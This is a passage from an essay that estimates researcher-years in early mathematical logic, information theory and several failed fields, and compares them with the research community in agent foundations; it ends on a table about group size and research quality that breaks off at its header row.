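Converting Church's authors into researcher-years requires guessing how long they stayed active. Many wrote a single article, while Russell and Hilbert returned to logic over decades. If the average was about five years, the arrival rates imply that about 35 people were active at a typical time before 1930 and about 70 in the early 1930s. The table spreads these authors over three periods, with fewer in the early years, and separates out those who worked mainly on logic. It assumes that these specialists spent half their working time on logic research and the others a quarter.

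| Period | Active authors | Mainly on logic | Their researcher-years | Others' researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1879–1900 | 20 | 4 | 44 | 88 |
| 1901–1918 | 35 | 6 | 54 | 130.5 |
| 1919–1936 | 60 | 20 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | | | 278 | 398.5 |

The four logicians in the earliest period are people like Frege, Peano, Ernst Schröder and Charles Sanders Peirce. The figure of 20 for the latest period is an average over 18 years. The four main centres together had about 20 logicians in the early 1930s, but fewer in 1919. Other logicians worked elsewhere, such as Skolem in Norway, Arend Heyting in the Netherlands and Lewis at Harvard.

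On these assumptions, the people who worked mainly on logic put in about 280 researcher-years, and everyone together put in about 680. The 280 figure is the better comparison with the 57.5 and 138 researcher-years for agent foundations, because it uses a similar rule for whom to count. It could reasonably be anywhere from 185 to 370, depending on whether teaching and other mathematics left these people a third or two-thirds of their time for logic.

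The broader figure is much less certain. If occasional authors spent a tenth of their time on logic and the others a third, the total falls to about 345. If those shares were half and two-thirds, it rises to nearly 1,170. A tenth may well be more accurate for a philosopher who wrote one article in five years. Goffman's results also suggest that many authors stayed only briefly. According to Harmon, Goffman divided symbolic logic up to 1932 into seven subfields and found that researchers who left one were unlikely to return to it. Sixty active authors across seven subfields is an average of fewer than nine in each.

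Goffman and Harmon used the works that Church marked as breakthroughs in his bibliography to calculate that logic produced a major discovery about every 12.5 years, which would mean four or five between 1879 and 1936. Dividing the field's 680 researcher-years by that number gives about 150 per discovery. This average is very rough and depends on one logician's opinion of his own subject, but it is a useful corrective to the 23 researcher-years for the decision problem. That figure counts only people who turned out to be on the right track, and leaves out those whose work in logic over the same years led nowhere in particular.

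### The mathematical profession

Early logicians came mainly from mathematics, and secondarily from philosophy. The best measure of the size of mathematics is the *Jahrbuch über die Fortschritte der Mathematik*, a German yearbook that tried to list every mathematical publication. Bielefeld University (2002) counted 882 entries for 1868 and 1,386 for 1876, and estimated that the whole series, which ended with the literature of 1942, contains more than 200,000. Its counts for most of the 1930s were incomplete. If annual entries had grown at a steady rate from 1868 and totalled 200,000 by the end of the series, they would have grown by about 2.6% a year and reached roughly 5,000 in 1936.

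If active mathematicians published one or two works a year, there were about 2,500 to 5,000 of them by then. The 60 or 70 active authors in logic would be 1% to 3% of that total, and the 20 who worked mainly on logic less than 1%. These percentages are a little too high, because some of the logicians were philosophers. The yearbook also covered mechanics and mathematical physics, so some of its authors were not strictly mathematicians.

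Wagner-Döbler (1999), in *William Goffman's "Mathematical approach to the prediction of scientific discovery"*, found that the main waves of activity in logic coincided with those in mathematics as a whole, and that fundamental contributions to logic appeared at the peaks. Logic, with 1% to 3% of the authors, was too small to have caused those waves. It probably benefited from whatever helped mathematics in general, such as new university posts.

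Mathematicians also paid for logic directly. Princeton, Harvard, the Institute for Advanced Study and four other institutions subsidised the first volume of Church's journal. Hilbert had earned one of the best chairs in Germany with his work on algebra and number theory, and that position allowed him to hire Bernays. King's College, Cambridge, elected Turing a fellow in 1935 for a dissertation on probability. The fellowship let him choose his own research, and he spent the following year on the decision problem.

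## How large the early information theory community was

Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories founded information theory, the mathematics of measuring and sending information, with a paper published in two parts in 1948. Perhaps 15 people worked on closely related problems during the 1940s, most of them part-time, for a total of roughly 36 researcher-years. Engineers then needed another 45 years, and probably thousands of researcher-years, to find practical ways of doing what Shannon had proved possible.

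### Before 1948

Communication engineers began working out parts of information theory in the 1920s. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, named about a dozen people whose earlier work was most relevant to Shannon's. In 1924 Harry Nyquist in the United States and Karl Küpfmüller in Germany showed that sending telegraph signals at a given speed requires a certain bandwidth, or range of frequencies. Four years later Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. By this measure, a symbol from an alphabet of 32 carries $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, and ten such symbols carry 50. Hartley did not account for noise or for some messages being more likely than others.

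Meanwhile, inventors found techniques that no theory explained. Edwin Armstrong's frequency modulation used extra bandwidth to overcome noise. Homer Dudley's vocoder transmitted speech in less bandwidth than the voice itself takes up. It sent slowly changing instructions to a machine at the other end, which imitated the speaker.

Soviet researchers independently did some of the same work. Vladimir Kotelnikov published a theorem in 1933 on how many measurements per second are enough to reconstruct a signal, and in the 1940s worked out how well an ideal receiver could resist noise. According to Pierce, he apparently reached one of Shannon's later results first, but Shannon had no access to it. In 1941 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published a theory of how to predict a random sequence from its past. Norbert Wiener developed a similar theory at MIT while designing anti-aircraft equipment,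 and Monoskop's *Information theory*, an annotated reading list, dates his classified report to February 1942. Because of this duplication, a headcount somewhat overstates the useful effort.

Varshney (2004), in *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory*, named seven people who had recognised by the late 1940s the need for a theory of the trade-offs between speed, bandwidth, noise and reliability: A. G. Clavier, C. W. Earp, Stanford Goldman, Jacques Laplume, William Tuller, Wiener and Shannon. Shannon produced the general theory alone, and an obituarist in *The Times*, quoted in *Claude Elwood Shannon 1916–2001* (2014), wrote that he laid down the general rules "single-handedly". But Wiener independently derived one of the theory's central formulas, and Tuller published his own argument for that formula in 1949.

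The count also depends on how broadly one defines information theory. *The Scientific Conceptualization of Information* (Aspray, 1985) covers a wider science that included computing and the brain, and credits six people with making it coherent: Shannon, Wiener, Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts, Alan Turing and John von Neumann. Turing and von Neumann had also contributed to early logic.

### What Bell Labs supplied

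Bell Labs was much larger than the research communities in either logic or agent foundations. INCOIS's *Publications from the Bell Telephone Laboratories* reproduces the science writer J. G. Crowther's figures for 1937, when the company had about 4,200 employees, including some 2,000 scientists. About 500 of its scientists had published research since 1920. Hardly any of them worked on a general theory of communication, so these figures measure the size of Shannon's workplace rather than his field.

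Shannon belonged to a group of mathematicians under Thornton Fry in the summer of 1940 and permanently from 1941. Neither Pierce nor Varshney gave the group's size. It would be a poor measure of the information theory community anyway, because the group's members spent much of their time helping engineers with other subjects. Fry (1941), in *Industrial Mathematics*, described such specialists' work as essentially consultative and noted that suitably trained people were scarce.

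Shannon's engineering colleagues wanted to know how good new transmission systems could get. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) begins with these systems, which used more bandwidth to get a clearer signal. In one of them, pulse-code modulation, the sender measures the height of a sound wave thousands of times a second and transmits each measurement as a number. Bell Labs publicly demonstrated a military version in October 1945. Shannon built his general theory on papers by Nyquist and Hartley.

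Bell Labs was also a good source of measurements. Ralph Potter published pictures showing how the frequencies in speech change over time, and S. O. Rice studied the mathematics of electrical noise. Shannon later measured printed English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. He estimated that each character carries about one bit of information, compared with about 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. Ernest Kretzmer made similar measurements of television pictures.

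Colleagues helped in other ways. Richard Hamming had invented a code that corrects errors made by computing machines, and Shannon used it as an example before Hamming published it. Pierce used to ask Shannon whether he had proved any new theorems, and had him write them in a notebook. Shannon's supervisor Hendrik Bode and others had to urge him to publish.

Shannon developed much of information theory at home, on nights and weekends, between 1940 and 1945. His main job at the company was cryptography, but that work contributed directly to the theory. Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, found that large parts of the 1948 paper came from a wartime report on cryptography. The job also gave Shannon a secure income while the theory was unfinished. He stayed until 1956, when he left for MIT, according to Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*.

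### The channel coding theorem

Shannon's most surprising result concerns noisy channels. Suppose a line randomly flips 11% of the bits it carries, turning 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s. The obvious remedy is to repeat each bit. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to 3.4%, but the message takes three times as long. With five repetitions, the error rate is 1.1%. Reducing errors further this way takes more and more repetitions, so the speed falls towards zero.

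Shannon proved that much better codes exist. If *p* is the share of bits that the line flips, its capacity is

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With *p* at 0.11, the capacity is almost exactly one half. At any speed below that, such as 400 bits of message for every 1,000 transmitted bits, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes. No code can do this above capacity. Lowering the error rate further takes longer blocks, which adds delay but doesn't reduce the speed.

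The proof relies on choosing codes at random. Suppose the sender represents each possible 400-bit message by a string of 1,000 random bits, called a codeword. There are then $2^{400}$ codewords. The line will flip about 110 of the 1,000 bits, and it can do so in roughly $2^{500}$ ways, so each codeword can plausibly arrive as any of about $2^{500}$ strings. There are $2^{1000}$ strings altogether. The chance that some wrong codeword could also have produced the string that arrived is therefore roughly

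$$\frac{2^{400}\times 2^{500}}{2^{1000}} = 2^{-100}$$

Confusion is extremely unlikely, and longer codewords make it even less likely. Since random codes do well on average, at least one good code must exist.

A receiver could not use such a code in practice, because to find the most likely message it would have to compare the incoming string with all $2^{400}$ codewords, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Peter Elias of MIT showed in 1955 that nearly all random codes perform essentially as well as the best ones. Good codes were therefore plentiful, but engineers needed one with enough structure for a machine to decode quickly.

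### The decade after the paper

Very few people took up the theory at first. In Pierce's account, the central contributions up to the end of 1950 came from Shannon and four others: Tuller, Rice, Hamming and the Swiss mathematician Marcel Golay. Rice calculated that the chance of an error can fall exponentially as codewords get longer, so engineers could roughly estimate how much delay a given reliability would require.

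Interest in the phrase "information theory" grew much faster. A symposium with that name met in London in September 1950 under the auspices of the Royal Society. *A History of the Theory of Information* (Cherry, 1951) is a version of the historical survey Cherry gave there. Shannon was a major participant, and Turing joined the discussion of artificial intelligence (Hodges, *Turing Sources*). Pierce thought the symposium's material largely irrelevant to Shannon's theory, so attendance would be a poor measure of how many people were working on that theory.

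The 1955 London symposium covered hearing, psychology and machine translation as well as communication. In a report that Kline quotes, the Bell Labs mathematician David Slepian said the best definition of information theory he could get there was "the sort of material on this program".

The Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE) set up a Professional Group on Information Theory in May 1951, which gave American engineers their own organisation. The IRE's national convention in March 1952 had three sessions on the subject, and a symposium in New York that October had five. But the group defined the subject broadly, to include almost any analysis of communication problems. dblp's *Transactions of the IRE Professional Group on Information Theory, Volume 1, 1953* lists a glossary of physiological terms among the first articles in the group's journal. The group's successor, the IEEE Information Theory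 Society, has over 3,000 members, but that figure is little guide to the size of the community in the 1950s.

A bibliography is a better proxy, but it needs to be discounted heavily. *A bibliography of Information Theory (communication theory-cybernetics)* (Stumpers, 1953) was 60 pages long. Stumpers added 17 pages in the *Supplement to a bibliography of information theory* (1955), 17 in the *Second supplement* (1957) and 27 in the *Third supplement* (1960). The three supplements average about nine pages a year, rising only slightly towards the end. If a page held 15 entries, they listed about 130 new works a year. Some of these were about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. If a third of the works were about Shannon's theory and each researcher wrote one a year, about 44 people were working on it.

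Early information theorists probably worked in small groups. MIT was one of the subject's main centres, but the information theory section of a report issued by its Research Laboratory of Electronics in April 1954 has only three authors, including Elias.

Mathematicians were slower than engineers to join the field. The probabilist Joseph Doob reviewed Shannon's paper in 1949 and complained that it wasn't always clear that "the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". Brockway McMillan of Bell Labs published a more careful treatment in 1953, and Aleksandr Khinchin did the same in the Soviet Union. Kolmogorov, Israel Gelfand and Akiva Yaglom extended Shannon's measure of information to more general mathematical objects in 1956. In 1957 Jacob Wolfowitz of Cornell proved a stronger version of the coding theorem. A handful of mathematicians thus made the theory rigorous in about nine years.

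The Soviet group is hard to measure from American sources. Varshney cites a four-page 1956 bibliography of Soviet work on noise, correlation and information theory, about a quarter as long as each of Stumpers's first two supplements. American bibliographers may well have missed a good deal of Soviet work.

Shannon came to think the subject was growing carelessly. In *The Bandwagon* (1956), he warned that researchers in biology, psychology, economics and other fields were borrowing his ideas partly because they were fashionable. He thought some of these applications were promising, but wrote that establishing them would take slow experimental work, not merely translating words like "entropy" into a new field. He also asked information theorists to raise their standards and publish only their best work, after careful criticism, because poor papers wasted readers' time.

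*The Bandwagon* gives only Shannon's opinion, with no figures on the quality of new papers, but he had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a subject he had founded. His warning suggests that much of the growth in the early 1950s added little to the core theory, so the number of people who called their work information theory is a poor measure of the effort that went into that theory.

### The search for practical codes

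Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, traced the attempts to find usable codes that came close to Shannon's limit. Their main example is a signal with random electrical noise. For bandwidth *W*, signal power *P* and noise power *N*, the capacity in bits per second is

$$C = W\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)$$

Wiener and Tuller also reached this formula. It gives the least power a sender needs at a given speed, so engineers could tell exactly how far each new code was from that minimum.

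The table shows roughly how much power per message bit each code needed, compared with using no code, to keep errors to one bit in 100,000. The percentages are converted from Costello and Forney's figures. The comparison is rough because the codes use different amounts of bandwidth.

| Code | Year | Main contributors | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | | | 100% |
| Hamming code, 31 bits | 1950 | Hamming | 81% |
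| Golay code, 23 bits | 1949 | Golay | 59% |
| Convolutional code with Viterbi decoding | 1955–1970 | Elias, Viterbi, Heller | about 25% |
| NASA's combined code | 1977 | Forney, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | 19% |
| Turbo code | 1993 | Berrou, Glavieux, Thitimajshima | 13% |
| Shannon's limit at the turbo code's speed | | | 11% |

In the 1960s most coding researchers used algebra to construct codewords that differ in as many places as possible, which guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors. They found some very useful codes, such as the Reed–Solomon codes used in spacecraft and compact discs, but algebra did not lead them to Shannon's limit. Their decoders usually began by turning each incoming signal into a definite 0 or 1, which threw away information about how clear the signal was. That alone meant the sender needed 1.6 to 2 times as much power.

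Elias and his students stayed closer to Shannon's random codes. One student, Robert Gallager, had worked out most of a solution by 1962. In a Gallager code, also called a low-density parity-check code, the bits of a codeword must satisfy many small rules, each requiring a few particular bits to contain an even number of 1s. The receiver starts with an estimate of how likely each bit is to be a 1. For each rule, it revises the estimate for each bit using the estimates for the other bits in that rule. It then combines the results from all the rules and repeats. The work per round grows roughly in proportion to the length of the codeword, whereas the work of comparing the received message with every possible codeword grows exponentially.

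Even a field with many active researchers can fail to check and build on a good idea. Gallager's codes were too complicated for the electronics of the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers largely forgot them for more than 30 years. Michael Tanner generalised them in 1981, but hardly anyone noticed his paper. Costello and Forney found it harder to explain why coding researchers kept ignoring Gallager's codes until the mid-1990s, since electronics had improved enormously by then.

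At a workshop in Florida in 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. He said that he and his colleagues had become a small, inbred group, cut off from reality, and showed a slide of rats in a crowded pen. Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back, holding an integrated circuit, and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney thought both men were partly right, since the algebraic approach was running out of large gains and better chips later made other codes practical.

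The breakthrough came from people outside the main group of coding theorists. Claude Berrou, a professor of chip design in France, studied a decoder after his colleague Alain Glavieux suggested that he build it in silicon. Berrou wondered whether feeding the decoder's output back in would improve the result. He and Glavieux presented turbo codes with Punya Thitimajshima at a conference in Geneva in 1993. The sender encodes the same message twice, the second time with its bits in scrambled order. Two decoders then take turns, each passing on only the new information it has produced about each bit, so that earlier estimates aren't counted again as new evidence.

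Many experts assumed that Berrou and his colleagues had made a mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the results within a year. David MacKay and Daniel Spielman, whose backgrounds were in physics and computer science, then independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's. Researchers later improved these codes until a simulated one needed only about 1% more power than the relevant limit. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) says the two families of codes have "solved", in quotation marks, the capacity problem for simple links between one sender and one receiver.

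Practical codes performed well before anyone proved that they could reach capacity. In 2006 Costello and Forney knew of such a proof for codes of Gallager's kind, but only for channels that lose symbols without altering any. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan proved that a new construction, called polar codes, could reach capacity on a broad class of noisy channels.

### Researcher-years

The totals below are rough estimates for work on the general theory of communication, including its early codes. They leave out most engineering and most of cybernetics.

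| Period | FTEs | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1924–1939 | 1 | 16 |
| 1940–1948 | 4 | 36 |
| 1949–1952 | 10 | 40 |
| 1953–1958 | 22 | 132 |
| Total | | 224 |

In the first period, people like Nyquist, Hartley and Kotelnikov each spent limited time on the subject. The second row is based on the assumption that 15 people gave it a quarter of their time, and the last on the assumption that the 44 active people estimated from Stumpers's bibliographies gave it half of theirs. The figure for 1949 to 1952 is a guess between those for the periods before and after it.

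Founding the theory therefore took about 52 researcher-years up to 1948, or between 26 and 104 if the staff estimate is halved or doubled. Shannon contributed only two to five of these, assuming he spent between a quarter and half of his time on the theory from 1940 to 1948. Counting everything in Stumpers's bibliographies gives a much larger total of about 900 researcher-years by 1960, assuming 15 entries on each of the 121 pages and half a researcher-year per entry.

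The search for codes took far more work. Costello and Forney named over 40 people who contributed to it by the mid-1990s. If each spent five years on the problem, they put in more than 200 researcher-years, but that leaves out everyone whose codes led nowhere. Suppose that 20 FTEs worked on coding from 1949 to 1960, 100 from 1961 to 1975 and 200 from 1976 to 1996. The total is then

$$20\times 12 + 100\times 15 + 200\times 21 = 5{,}940$$

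No census supports these staff numbers, and the true total could easily be half or twice as large. Even 3,000 researcher-years would be more than 50 times the founding effort. Part of this work was ordinary engineering, and much of it went into codes that were useful but did not approach Shannon's limit. Some of the 45 years were also spent waiting for better electronics, and more coding theorists could not have sped that up much.

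One student finished part of Shannon's programme more quickly, with a class project four years after the 1948 paper. Shannon and Robert Fano of MIT had a method for compressing messages, but it came close to the best possible result only for very long blocks of symbols. In 1952 David Huffman, a student in Fano's class, found how to construct the best code of this kind for any list of symbols and probabilities. He repeatedly combined the two least likely symbols into one until a single symbol remained, then read the codewords off the resulting tree.

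## What the historical comparison can and cannot show

On average, agent foundations has had about as many full-time researchers as early mathematical logic, and more than information theory had before 1948. Its total effort is smaller than logic's mainly because it is so young. The table gives the estimates for all three fields. A feeder discipline is the established profession that supplies a young field with trained people, critics and jobs.

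| | Agent foundations | Early logic | Early information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2026, 15 years | 1879–1936, 58 years | 1924–1948, 25 years |
| Active researchers | About 15 FTEs now | 20 mainly on logic, 60 in all, between the wars | 15 in the 1940s, or about 4 FTEs |
| Researcher-years | Narrow: 57.5 (45–83). Middle: 138 (130–265) | 280 (185–370) | 52 (26–104) |
| Average FTEs over the period | 4 or 9 | 5 | 2 |
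| Feeder discipline | Mathematics and computer science, for people but rarely for jobs | Mathematics, then philosophy | Electrical engineering and mathematics |
| Training route | Often a degree in another subject, then weeks or months of workshops and fellowships | Doctorates and years of seminars | A degree, then work in an industrial laboratory |
| How to recognise success | Proofs, but no agreed test of the definitions | Proofs that settle exact questions | A proved limit to compare with real equipment |

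The ranges in brackets come from changing the main assumptions one at a time, so the true figures could lie outside them.

Founding information theory took about as much work as the narrow total for agent foundations, and work on Hilbert's decision problem took about 23 researcher-years, so neither fits the shortage explanation. Logic as a whole fits better, at twice the middle total for agent foundations and five times the narrow one. The search for practical codes fits best, at roughly 6,000 researcher-years. Whether the shortage explanation holds therefore depends on which achievement agent foundations is supposed to match. An agreed definition of an agent might resemble Shannon's definition of capacity, while a theory engineers could use to show that a particular AI system is safe may be closer to the practical codes.

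Another approach is to apply early logic's rate of discovery to agent foundations. Goffman and Harmon's figure of one major discovery every 12.5 years is equivalent to about one per 60 researcher-years if only specialists count, or one per 150 if occasional authors count too. At those rates, agent foundations should have produced between 0.4 and 2.3 major discoveries by now. If discoveries come at random, a field as productive as early logic would still have a 10% to 68% chance of having made none. Agent foundations may already have made one, if logical induction counts, though nobody can yet judge that with the hindsight Church had about Frege. The record so far does not show that agent foundations is less productive than early logic was.

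### Fields that nobody remembers

Logic and information theory are in the table because they succeeded, and this can make small fields look more promising than they are. Suppose that 200 small fields and 10 large ones start, and that 5% of the small ones and half of the large ones succeed. A historian who studied only the successful fields would find that two-thirds of them (10 of 15) were small, even though a new small field had a 95% chance of failure.

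Failed small fields leave few records. If a dozen people spent the 1930s on a theory that led nowhere, they probably had no society to publish a membership list and nobody like Alonzo Church to catalogue their papers. Most of the failures historians can study became fashionable first, so they are not typical either. Three are still useful because their ambitions were as broad as those of agent foundations.

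### Cybernetics

Cybernetics took shape partly at ten conferences that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation hosted between 1946 and 1953. The attendance lists in the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* include 21 core members at the first meeting, and 27 core members and 43 other guests over the whole series, for a total of 70 people. Each meeting lasted two or three days. At 25 people per meeting, the discussions came to about two researcher-years, so the lists measure the size of a network and give little indication of how much research its members did outside the meetings.

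The group could catch mistakes. In 1949 John von Neumann sent a message arguing that the brain has too few neurons to explain human abilities, and Walter Pitts showed that the calculation was wrong. But the members could not settle their larger disagreements. At the first meeting they argued about whether the brain works more like a digital or an analog device, and they were still arguing about it at the seventh. Max Delbrück, a geneticist whom von Neumann had wanted in the group, came once and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme". Von Neumann and Norbert Wiener stopped attending after the seventh conference. When the chairman, Warren McCulloch, had to write up the group's agreements at the end, he reported that the most notable was that members had "learned to know one another a bit better".

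Fremont-Smith did not get his unified science, but some of the ideas lasted. The American Society for Cybernetics notes that Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who wrote a history of the group, treats cybernetics as a forerunner of artificial intelligence and cognitive science.

### General systems theory

Supporters of general systems theory wanted principles that applied to every kind of system, from cells to economies. Ralph Gerard, a member of the Macy core group, founded a society for the subject in 1954 with the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the economist Kenneth Boulding and the mathematician Anatol Rapoport. According to LittleSis, an online database of people and organisations, seventy people attended the founding meeting. The society had about 1,100 individual members in 1971, and an undated page from IFSR, a federation of systems societies, lists 523. The Association for Symbolic Logic had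 only 160 to 240 members in 1936.

General systems research never produced a general theory. Troncale (1985), himself a researcher in the field, listed 33 obstacles to its research in *The Future of General Systems Research*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *General Systems Theory*, found many interesting articles in the early volumes of the society's yearbook but "nothing remotely resembling a general theory of systems". *Systems Theory and Cybernetics* (2021) describes separate research traditions whose members used the same terms for quite different bodies of work. In a society of 1,100 people who are not working on the same problem, members may check each other's work less than Warsaw's ten logicians did.

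### Catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory is the mathematics of sudden jumps that result from gradual change. Suppose a system settles at a value *x* that satisfies

$$x^3 - 3x = c$$

and someone slowly increases *c*. As long as *c* is between −2 and 2, the system has two stable values, one low and one high. A system that starts at the low value stays near it until *c* reaches 2. At that point *x* is −1, the low stable value disappears, and the system jumps to 2. Lowering *c* slightly does not bring it back, because the high value remains stable until *c* falls to −2.

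The mathematician René Thom found that when up to four quantities like *c* can vary, such jumps come in only seven basic types. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) names seven people who worked on the classification itself, close to the nine who worked directly on the decision problem. Hassler Whitney found the two simplest types in 1955, Thom developed the list, Bernard Malgrange and John Mather supplied rigorous proofs, and three Russian mathematicians later extended it.

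Christopher Zeeman and others then applied the theory to stock market crashes, cities and prison riots. In a model of unrest at Gartree Prison in 1972, Zeeman measured tension by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler attacked this kind of work in 1977 and 1978. Rosser defended many uses of the theory in economics, but thought most of the criticism of the prison model was valid.

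Catastrophe theory disappeared from much of social science but not from mathematics, although Szpiro (2006), in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, wrote that it disappeared from the scholarly literature. *Catastrophe Theory*, a review for the US Navy (Johnson and Lacher, 1983), included an assessment by the mathematician Ian Stewart, who regarded the elementary theory as essentially finished and its uses in physics as sound. He called most of the social science models speculative. Physicists could derive the jumps from equations they already trusted, whereas social scientists had to guess that a jump of the right type was there. The theory thus succeeded with a handful of mathematicians and failed with a much wider group of users, though nobody seems to have counted that group.

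### Whether headcount separates successes from failures

In these cases, the fields that failed were larger than the ones that succeeded. Cybernetics and general systems theory each attracted about 70 people early on, several times as many as worked on the decision problem or on information theory in the 1940s. The comparison is rough, since someone who attends a meeting may do no research. It is also biased, because people remember these failures partly for the following they attracted. If the record included every failed group of five, small size might look much worse. A fair test would take a list of new fields from, say, a 1900 yearbook and follow all of them, including those since forgotten.

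The researchers who succeeded had clearer ways to tell whether they had. A proof could settle the decision problem in either direction, and engineers could compare a real telephone line with Shannon's limit. No proof or measurement could have shown that the Macy group had unified the sciences. Hindsight may exaggerate this difference, since a question looks better posed once somebody has answered it.

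Proof can settle only some questions in agent foundations. It can show that a reasoner meets the definition of a logical inductor, but not that a definition of agency is the right one. Logicians had the same difficulty defining a procedure, and came to trust Church's definition partly because Gödel's and Turing's turned out to be equivalent to it. Researchers have not yet found a similar equivalence among definitions of an agent.

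### Choosing a starting date

The decision problem took eight years to settle counting from Hilbert and Ackermann's textbook, 57 counting from Frege, and 270 counting from Leibniz, the earliest author in Church's bibliography. Historians choose among such starting dates when they already know the outcome. Aubin and Dalmedico (2002) faced this problem with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. They traced its origins largely as Stephen Smale, one of its leading figures, had described them. They thought the result was convincing but only a reconstruction, and other prominent researchers had given very different accounts of the field's origins.

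How agent foundations compares with logic depends heavily on the start date. By the estimates for specialists, logic had taken 57.5 researcher-years by about 1905 and 138 by about 1922. In 1905 logicians were still dealing with Bertrand Russell's discovery that Frege's later system contradicted itself, and in 1922 Gödel had not published anything. Agent foundations is therefore not obviously behind if the count starts with Frege, but if it starts in 1928, the field has already used more than twice the effort that the decision problem needed. The later date is a fair comparison only for problems stated as exactly as Hilbert and Ackermann stated theirs, and agent foundations has few of those.

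### Inherited ideas

Agent foundations started with more existing theory than either of the older fields did. Its first researchers could use probability theory, game theory, Turing's machines and Löb's theorem, while Frege had to invent his own logic. Researchers had to modify some of these tools before they were useful. Standard probability theory, for example, requires a perfect reasoner to be certain of every digit of π.

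If the count leaves out the earlier research that the older fields built on, they also appear to have needed less work than they did. Including all the specialist work on logic from 1879 to 1927 raises the total for the decision problem from 23 researcher-years to about 210. But counting the same way would add most of logic and probability theory to the total for agent foundations. Including earlier research therefore raises every field's total without showing which field used its researchers better.

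Researchers can also fail to notice what they have inherited. Around 1960 Smale came across Henri Poincaré's work on extremely tangled orbits by chance, while browsing the collected works of George Birkhoff, who had taught at Harvard for three decades. Specialists at the conferences Smale attended did not know about it. According to Aubin and Dalmedico, these specialists included an active, military-funded community around Solomon Lefschetz at Princeton, so a shortage of people probably doesn't explain the oversight. Lefschetz's group was interested in a different type of system and had little reason to look.

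### Talent and training

Gödel, Turing and Shannon were exceptional, and perhaps each was worth twenty ordinary researchers. If so, we can infer little from headcounts about what a field of ordinary researchers could do. But the fields that fell short also had exceptional people. Von Neumann worked on Hilbert's programme before he joined the Macy group, Shannon attended three of its conferences, and Thom had won the Fields Medal. Such talent was not enough to make a field succeed, though it may have been necessary.

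It is also hard to compare talent fairly while a field is young, because people get their reputations by succeeding. Turing was an unknown 23-year-old when he started on the decision problem.

Differences in training are easier to see, and the table shows how large they are. If weaker training has made agent foundations researchers half as productive as the early logicians, their 138 researcher-years are equivalent to 69 of the logicians'. That is still more than either the decision problem or the founding of information theory took.

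The range of skills a field needs can also set a minimum size for a group. Johnson and Lacher thought that testing a catastrophe model on social data should involve competence in mathematics, statistics and social science, which would usually take at least two people. If agent foundations needs an equally rare combination of skills, such as logic, philosophy and practical machine learning, a very small group could lack one of them, however good its members are.

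### Working to a deadline

Early logic and information theory had no deadline. Coding theorists overlooked Gallager's codes for 30 years, and in the meantime engineers used codes that needed more power but still worked. Agent foundations researchers, by contrast, want their results before very powerful AI arrives.

A deadline raises the number of people a field needs, because the amount of work stays the same. Four researchers would take 70 years to put in the 280 researcher-years that specialists gave to early logic. The 15.5 FTEs now in agent foundations would take 18 years, and finishing in five years would require 56 FTEs. These figures assume the work can be done in parallel, which is doubtful, since Turing could not have started before someone had posed the problem. A community that was large enough for logic in 1936 may therefore be too small for agent foundations, even if the problems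 are equally hard.

A field of this size can make fundamental progress, since a small number of people were enough for the decision problem and the founding of information theory. Whether so few are usually enough is unknown, because nobody knows how many groups of that size failed. These examples also leave open whether a larger field would have made much more progress.

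## Measured effects of group size and field size on research

Nobody can test how logic would have developed in the 1930s with twice as many logicians, but measurements of other fields can help to show how much difference extra people make. Researchers have compared university groups of different sizes, fitted equations to the growth of new fields, and followed scientists whose number of colleagues suddenly fell or rose. Nearly all of this evidence comes from subjects with university departments, so some of it applies only loosely to agent foundations.

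### Quality per person in larger groups

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, built a mathematical model of the productivity threshold. Suppose that each researcher working alone does work worth *a*. If colleagues had no effect on each other, a group of *N* people would have a total strength of *aN*, and quality per person would be the same in every group. But colleagues do help each other. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and if each pair adds *b*, the total strength is

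$$S = aN + \frac{b}{2}N(N-1)$$

Dividing by *N* gives the quality per person:

$$s = \left(a-\frac{b}{2}\right) + \frac{b}{2}N$$

Each extra colleague therefore raises everyone's average quality by *b*/2.

This can't go on forever, because nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of people. Above some size $N_c$, the group splits into subgroups. A newcomer then mostly helps the members of one subgroup, and quality per person rises slowly or not at all. The model therefore consists of two straight lines, with a smaller slope above the threshold:

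$$s = \begin{cases} a_1 + b_1N & \text{if } N \le N_c\\ a_2 + b_2N & \text{if } N \ge N_c\end{cases}$$

Kenna and Berche tested the model on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels of experts graded the research of university staff. They converted the grades into a score out of 100 with the formula England used to distribute research money. World-leading research counted in full, internationally excellent research for three-sevenths, internationally recognised research for one-seventh, and anything lower for nothing. They plotted each group's score against its size. *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010) defines a "group" as everyone one university submitted in one subject. That is closer to a department than to a team working on one problem.

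In *Statistics of statisticians*, Kenna and Berche (2011) had data on 45 applied mathematics groups, with between one and about 80 members. They estimated that the quality of a group of *N* people is 5 + 2.5*N* up to about 12 people and 32 + 0.4*N* above that. The table applies the formula for smaller groups, and its last column shows the total strength of ten people if they all work in groups of the given size.

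| Group size | Pairs | Quality per person | Strength of the group | Strength of ten people |
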